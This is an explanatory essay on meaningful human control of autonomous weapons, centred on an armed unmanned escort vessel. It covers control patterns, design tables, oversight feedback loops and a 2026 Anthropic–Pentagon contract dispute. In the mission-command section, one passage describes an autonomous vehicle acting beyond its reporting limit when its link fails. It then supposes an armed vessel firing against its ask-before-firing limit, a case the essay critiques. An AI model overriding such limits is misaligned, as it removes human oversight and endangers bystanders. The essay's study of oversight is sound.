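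- *A person takes over.* The vessel patrols by itself while an officer watches. When the officer sees a boat that may be in distress, he or she takes command.
- *A person decides beforehand.* The captain orders the vessel never to fire on a boat that has stopped. At sea, the vessel only has to measure the boat's speed. Several people can share this work, for instance if the fleet's lawyers set some limits and the captain adds others.
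- *A person does both.* The captain's order stands, and the officer also looks at the current picture before each shot.
- *The machine recognises the issue and hands over.* The software detects possible signs of distress and alerts the officer, but it doesn't decide what to do.
- *The machine decides.* An *artificial moral agent* uses a computational model of morality to choose by itself whether to fire, wait or help.

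The first pattern depends on a person staying alert through hours when nothing happens. The handover pattern avoids this, but the software can alert the officer only to issues it recognises. If nobody trained it to recognise people baling out a boat, it won't alert the officer to them. The designers could reverse the default, so that the vessel acts alone only when a boat matches a list of routine cases and refers every other boat to the officer. That would catch more unforeseen situations but interrupt the officer more often, which the soldiers in the TNO study wanted to avoid.

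Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that confirming each attack at the last moment may protect drone operators from the distress of killing at long range. They don't report testing this, and giving operators the final decision could just as well increase their distress.

Artificial moral agents are the most disputed option. Critics argue that they are incompatible with meaningful human control because a machine makes the moral decision. They also argue that a machine without fear, grief or regret can only simulate morality. Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that if all the values in the model come from people, people might be said to control its decisions indirectly. They add that this may be the only feasible kind of control for very capable machines in complex settings.

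The strength of that reply depends on the process that put the values in. An artificial moral agent for the vessel would have many more weights than the surveillance drone's scoring formula, and the people who set them would need to know what each one does when a boat approaches. The health professionals in the TNO experiment did not feel responsible for software that followed their own stated preferences. If captains react the same way, people will have shaped the vessel's decisions, but nobody will regard those decisions as their own.

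### Time to think or knowledge of the facts

Prior control allows more time to think than real-time control, but with less knowledge of the facts. The right balance between them depends on how quickly the facts change and how long a decision takes.

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass say that prior control requires *anticipatory awareness*, the ability to imagine the morally important features of a future situation. In one example, a drone is sent to photograph a village from low altitude along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it encounters a funeral procession, the person who planned the route has failed to anticipate this and may have lost control of the drone in the morally relevant sense.

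A simple model shows how quickly advance decisions can go out of date. Suppose that something which would change the decision happens at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that the orders still fit the facts after t hours is

P = e^(−t/10).

About 98% of orders would still fit after ten minutes, 82% after two hours, and 9% after a day. In a busy harbour, where a change that makes an order unsuitable happens every hour on average, only 14% would still fit after two hours. This decline helps to explain the design of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles in search of a particular radar signal and attacks without a further order. It flies for at most two hours, so its user has to predict only that far ahead, and its makers didn't design it for cities.

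Real-time control requires detecting attackers farther away. An attack craft at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile a minute. If the watch officer needs one minute to notice it, one to understand the situation and two to decide, the vessel has to detect the craft at least two miles outside the frigate's inner circle. The outer circle gives the officer six minutes, two more than needed. If the officer spends the first two and a half minutes on another boat, too little time remains.

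Several people can share real-time control. The crew of an armed Reaper drone includes a pilot, a sensor operator, a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. No single member needs to understand the whole situation, but the crew together must, so their communication is as important as what each one sees.

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass recommend direct control for unpredictable and risky tasks. They see a case for more delegation when events are fast, links are poor, the machine has to stay silent, or there are too many machines to supervise. In war, the conditions that call for direct control often coincide with those that favour delegation. If an enemy jams the vessel's link while fishing boats surround it, the situation is too unpredictable for advance orders to fire, and nobody can take over. Such a situation should fall outside the domain, and the vessel should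 hold fire.

Holding fire isn't always safest for civilians, however. Elands and colleagues imagine a UN compound under attack by dozens of small drones carrying grenades, while villagers flee towards it. The commander uses a camera drone to avoid shooting down attackers above the refugees. When the picture disappears, the commander can keep firing blind, stop, or switch the defence system to automatic. The system still receives the camera drone's data and won't attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Stopping would also endanger the refugees, because the first of them are about to reach the compound. The commander chooses automatic, which works for a while. This hypothetical case shows why the designers need a fallback for each situation rather than one rule for every lost link, since the frigate has other guns that its crew can aim and the compound has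 no equally good alternative.

### Design choices for the armed vessel

The table links the vessel's decision points to design choices. The first seven rows come from the scenario walkthrough. The row on certainty comes from the calculation of error rates, and the row on bursts comes from the hazard analysis. The last row comes from experiments on how often people accept wrong advice, and from monitoring in service.

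| Decision point | Who decides, and when | Design choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How large to make the outer circle | Captain, with the fishing cooperative's advice, before the mission | A marked lane lets boats leave the harbour without a hail |
| What the vessel does without a link | Captain, before the mission | The gun locks, the vessel returns, and the frigate's own guns and lookouts take over |
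| How the software ranks boats | Captain and designers, before the mission | The screen lists boats by how soon they could reach the inner circle |
| Whether to fire on a converging boat | Watch officer, in real time | A second officer joins when more than six boats approach |
| What to do about a boat in distress | Captain, in real time | The software flags possible distress, and the vessel can release a life raft |
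| When to fire on an accelerating boat | Watch officer, in real time, within the captain's rules | The vessel keeps moving to positions with a clear line of fire |
| Whether to send a launch for survivors | Captain, in real time | The life raft keeps survivors out of the water while the captain decides |
| How certain the classifier must be | Naval command, before deployment | Engineers can't change the setting alone, and a log records who approved it and why |
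| How long the gun fires | Watch officer, for each burst | Bursts are short, and each needs a new order |
| When to stop using the gun | Naval command, from trial and service records | The gun stays locked if officers accept more than one false test alarm in ten |

Some of these design choices reduce the moral conflict. For example, a life raft on an unmanned vessel makes the captain's choice about a boat in distress less stark, and an attacker who fakes distress gains only the raft.

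Other choices shift the burden elsewhere. When twelve boats converge at 6 knots, one officer has two and a half minutes for each, and two officers have five. Moving the outer circle from four miles to seven would also give one officer five minutes per boat, but it would triple the area the circle covers (7²/4² ≈ 3.1) and take in much more of the fishing grounds. Adding a second officer takes up some of the navy's crew time but places no burden on the fishermen. When the vessel moves to keep a clear line of fire, it may leave a gap on one side of the frigate.

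A contractor can't build "sufficient human control" without knowing what counts as sufficient. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe a NATO research group's attempt to solve this problem. The group distinguished six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. For each, the group drafted sample requirements with blanks for a project team to fill in. The vessel's requirement on time might read: "When twelve boats approach together at 6 knots, the system shall give each of two trained officers at least five minutes per boat." The navy can test this with a crew and twelve hired boats.

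Figures like these help to expose *nominal* human control, where a person is part of the system mainly to satisfy a policy and has no real influence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow another check from research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should answer only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they can control. A watch officer who may order a ceasefire but can't interrupt a ten-second burst has authority over something they can't control. The shorter burst in the table corrects this. The navy should also be able to trace any outcome to the human decisions behind it, so the log records who approved the classifier's setting.

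### Feedback from tests and use

Some of these choices will turn out to be wrong. TNO's *socio-technical feedback loop*, which Heijnen and colleagues describe, treats the design as something that people keep revising for as long as the system is in use. It consists of four nested loops:

- *Governance* sets the laws, policies and principles, and changes over years.
- *Design* turns these into roles, tasks and requirements.
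- *Development* builds the system, trains the people and tests both together.
- *Operation* configures the system for a mission, uses it and reviews the results.

Each loop sets limits for the faster ones inside it and receives feedback from them. Heijnen and colleagues illustrate this with remotely activated guns that protect the gate of an urban base against car bombs. A weapons review leads to requirements for the guards' controls and for automatic responses to failures. Once the guns are in use, incidents may lead to better training, a new design or even a change in the ethical principles behind the review.

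During development, a programmer who has to decide how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour should send the question back to the design loop instead of answering it alone. For example, a programmer might discover that the vessel's camera can't distinguish a stopped boat from one drifting towards the frigate. The captain's order never to fire on a stopped boat would then have no clear meaning, and the captain would have to clarify it.

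A mission may begin months after a system is delivered, and somebody then has to adapt the system's limits to the new place. This part of operation is easy to overlook, and Heijnen and colleagues found a lack of methods for it. For example, a vessel configured for one coast could be sent to another where fishermen use faster boats, and it might be nobody's job to check the settings.

Elands and colleagues add a periodic check by a team of lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and outside organisations, all with a mandate to decide. This gives critics more influence than a consultation would. But no institution yet judges whether such a team represents everyone it should, and the government would probably choose its members.

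The NATO group's life cycle is similar and includes a debrief after missions that examines the crew's procedures as well as the machine. Boardman and McNeish consider this especially important after engineers retrain a model or a force moves it to a new setting. They identify two problems that the life cycle doesn't solve. Reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be difficult, and people may control each system but lose control of what the systems do together. For example, if the vessel, a surveillance drone and the frigate's radar all feed one list of contacts, an error in the drone's software can put a false target on the officer's screen.

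Both schemes are sensible ways to organise the work, but neither comes with evidence that armed forces using it do less harm. Heijnen and colleagues were still testing theirs on realistic cases when they described it.

### Control or command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and colleagues object to the aim behind all these arrangements. To them, it seems paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them to what a person can supervise. Continuous supervision also gives an enemy a link to attack. They propose replacing control with command. Under *mission command*, which many Western armies say they follow, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and leave the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines in a similar way.

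In their story of the wounded soldier, the commander tells the unmanned vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves this once the message arrives.

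The vehicle's choice seems right, because delay could have killed the soldier. But suppose the armed vessel had the same freedom. Its captain's intent is to protect the frigate, and its limit is to ask before firing. If the link failed as a fast boat approached, and the vessel put the intent above the limit as the vehicle did, it would fire. Command in this sense is much easier to accept for evacuation or transport than for weapons, because the vehicle's detour mainly affected the soldier it was meant to save, while a mistake by the vessel would kill strangers.

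The dispute is partly about how to define control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and their objection is strong under that definition. Van Diggelen and colleagues and Boardman and McNeish also count limits that people set in advance, so by their definition the commander's priorities and the 5% threshold are prior control.

Two papers disagree about how much an order may leave to the machine. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass accept that a person can control a machine by giving it a goal, but only if that person can anticipate the circumstances and knows how the machine will turn the goal into actions. They think an order such as "win the battle" would fail this test. Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences, as training and doctrine shape an officer's, without trying to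 predict every action. Abbass co-wrote both papers, so the positions may be closer than they look. For a weapon, the stricter test is better, because a commander who can't predict whom it will attack can't judge whether the attack would be lawful.

Hepworth and colleagues concede several limits. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the mutual trust that mission command relies on can't exist between them. Building a shared understanding between people and machines is an unsolved research problem. Their proposal also depends heavily on communication, which fails in their story. They correctly argue that a chain of responsible people always stands behind a machine, but the problem of many hands can arise in any such chain.

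Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed a more cautious version. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. In an *advance control directive*, commanders authorise a system's future actions after working with it in trials and simulations. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence system that reacts faster than people can think, and speed up an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could follow what each one does.

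This is prior control with thorough preparation, since the captain could watch the vessel meet a hundred simulated boats before signing anything. But the medical comparison fails in one respect, because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their agreement.

### Who can impose the limits

A captain who locks a gun or an engineer who programs a boundary works within what their government allows. In 2026 a dispute in the United States tested whether a supplier can set limits of its own. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any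 lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused this term on 26 February.

In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic, which had already said that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on fully autonomous weapons, went to court. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

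The appeals case was about procurement security and doesn't settle whether the restriction on weapons was wise, a question with reasonable arguments on both sides. A supplier knows its software's weaknesses, and a contract clause can keep the software out of uses for which it is too unreliable. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and those managers could drop the clause whenever it suited them. An armed force also has good reason to worry about software that someone else can restrict during an operation.

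A supplier's limit applies only to its own product, and the customer can buy from a competitor. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, and countries have not agreed on a binding rule about human control. In the United States, the conditions in which an autonomous weapon may operate therefore depend mainly on the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and on whatever Congress adds.
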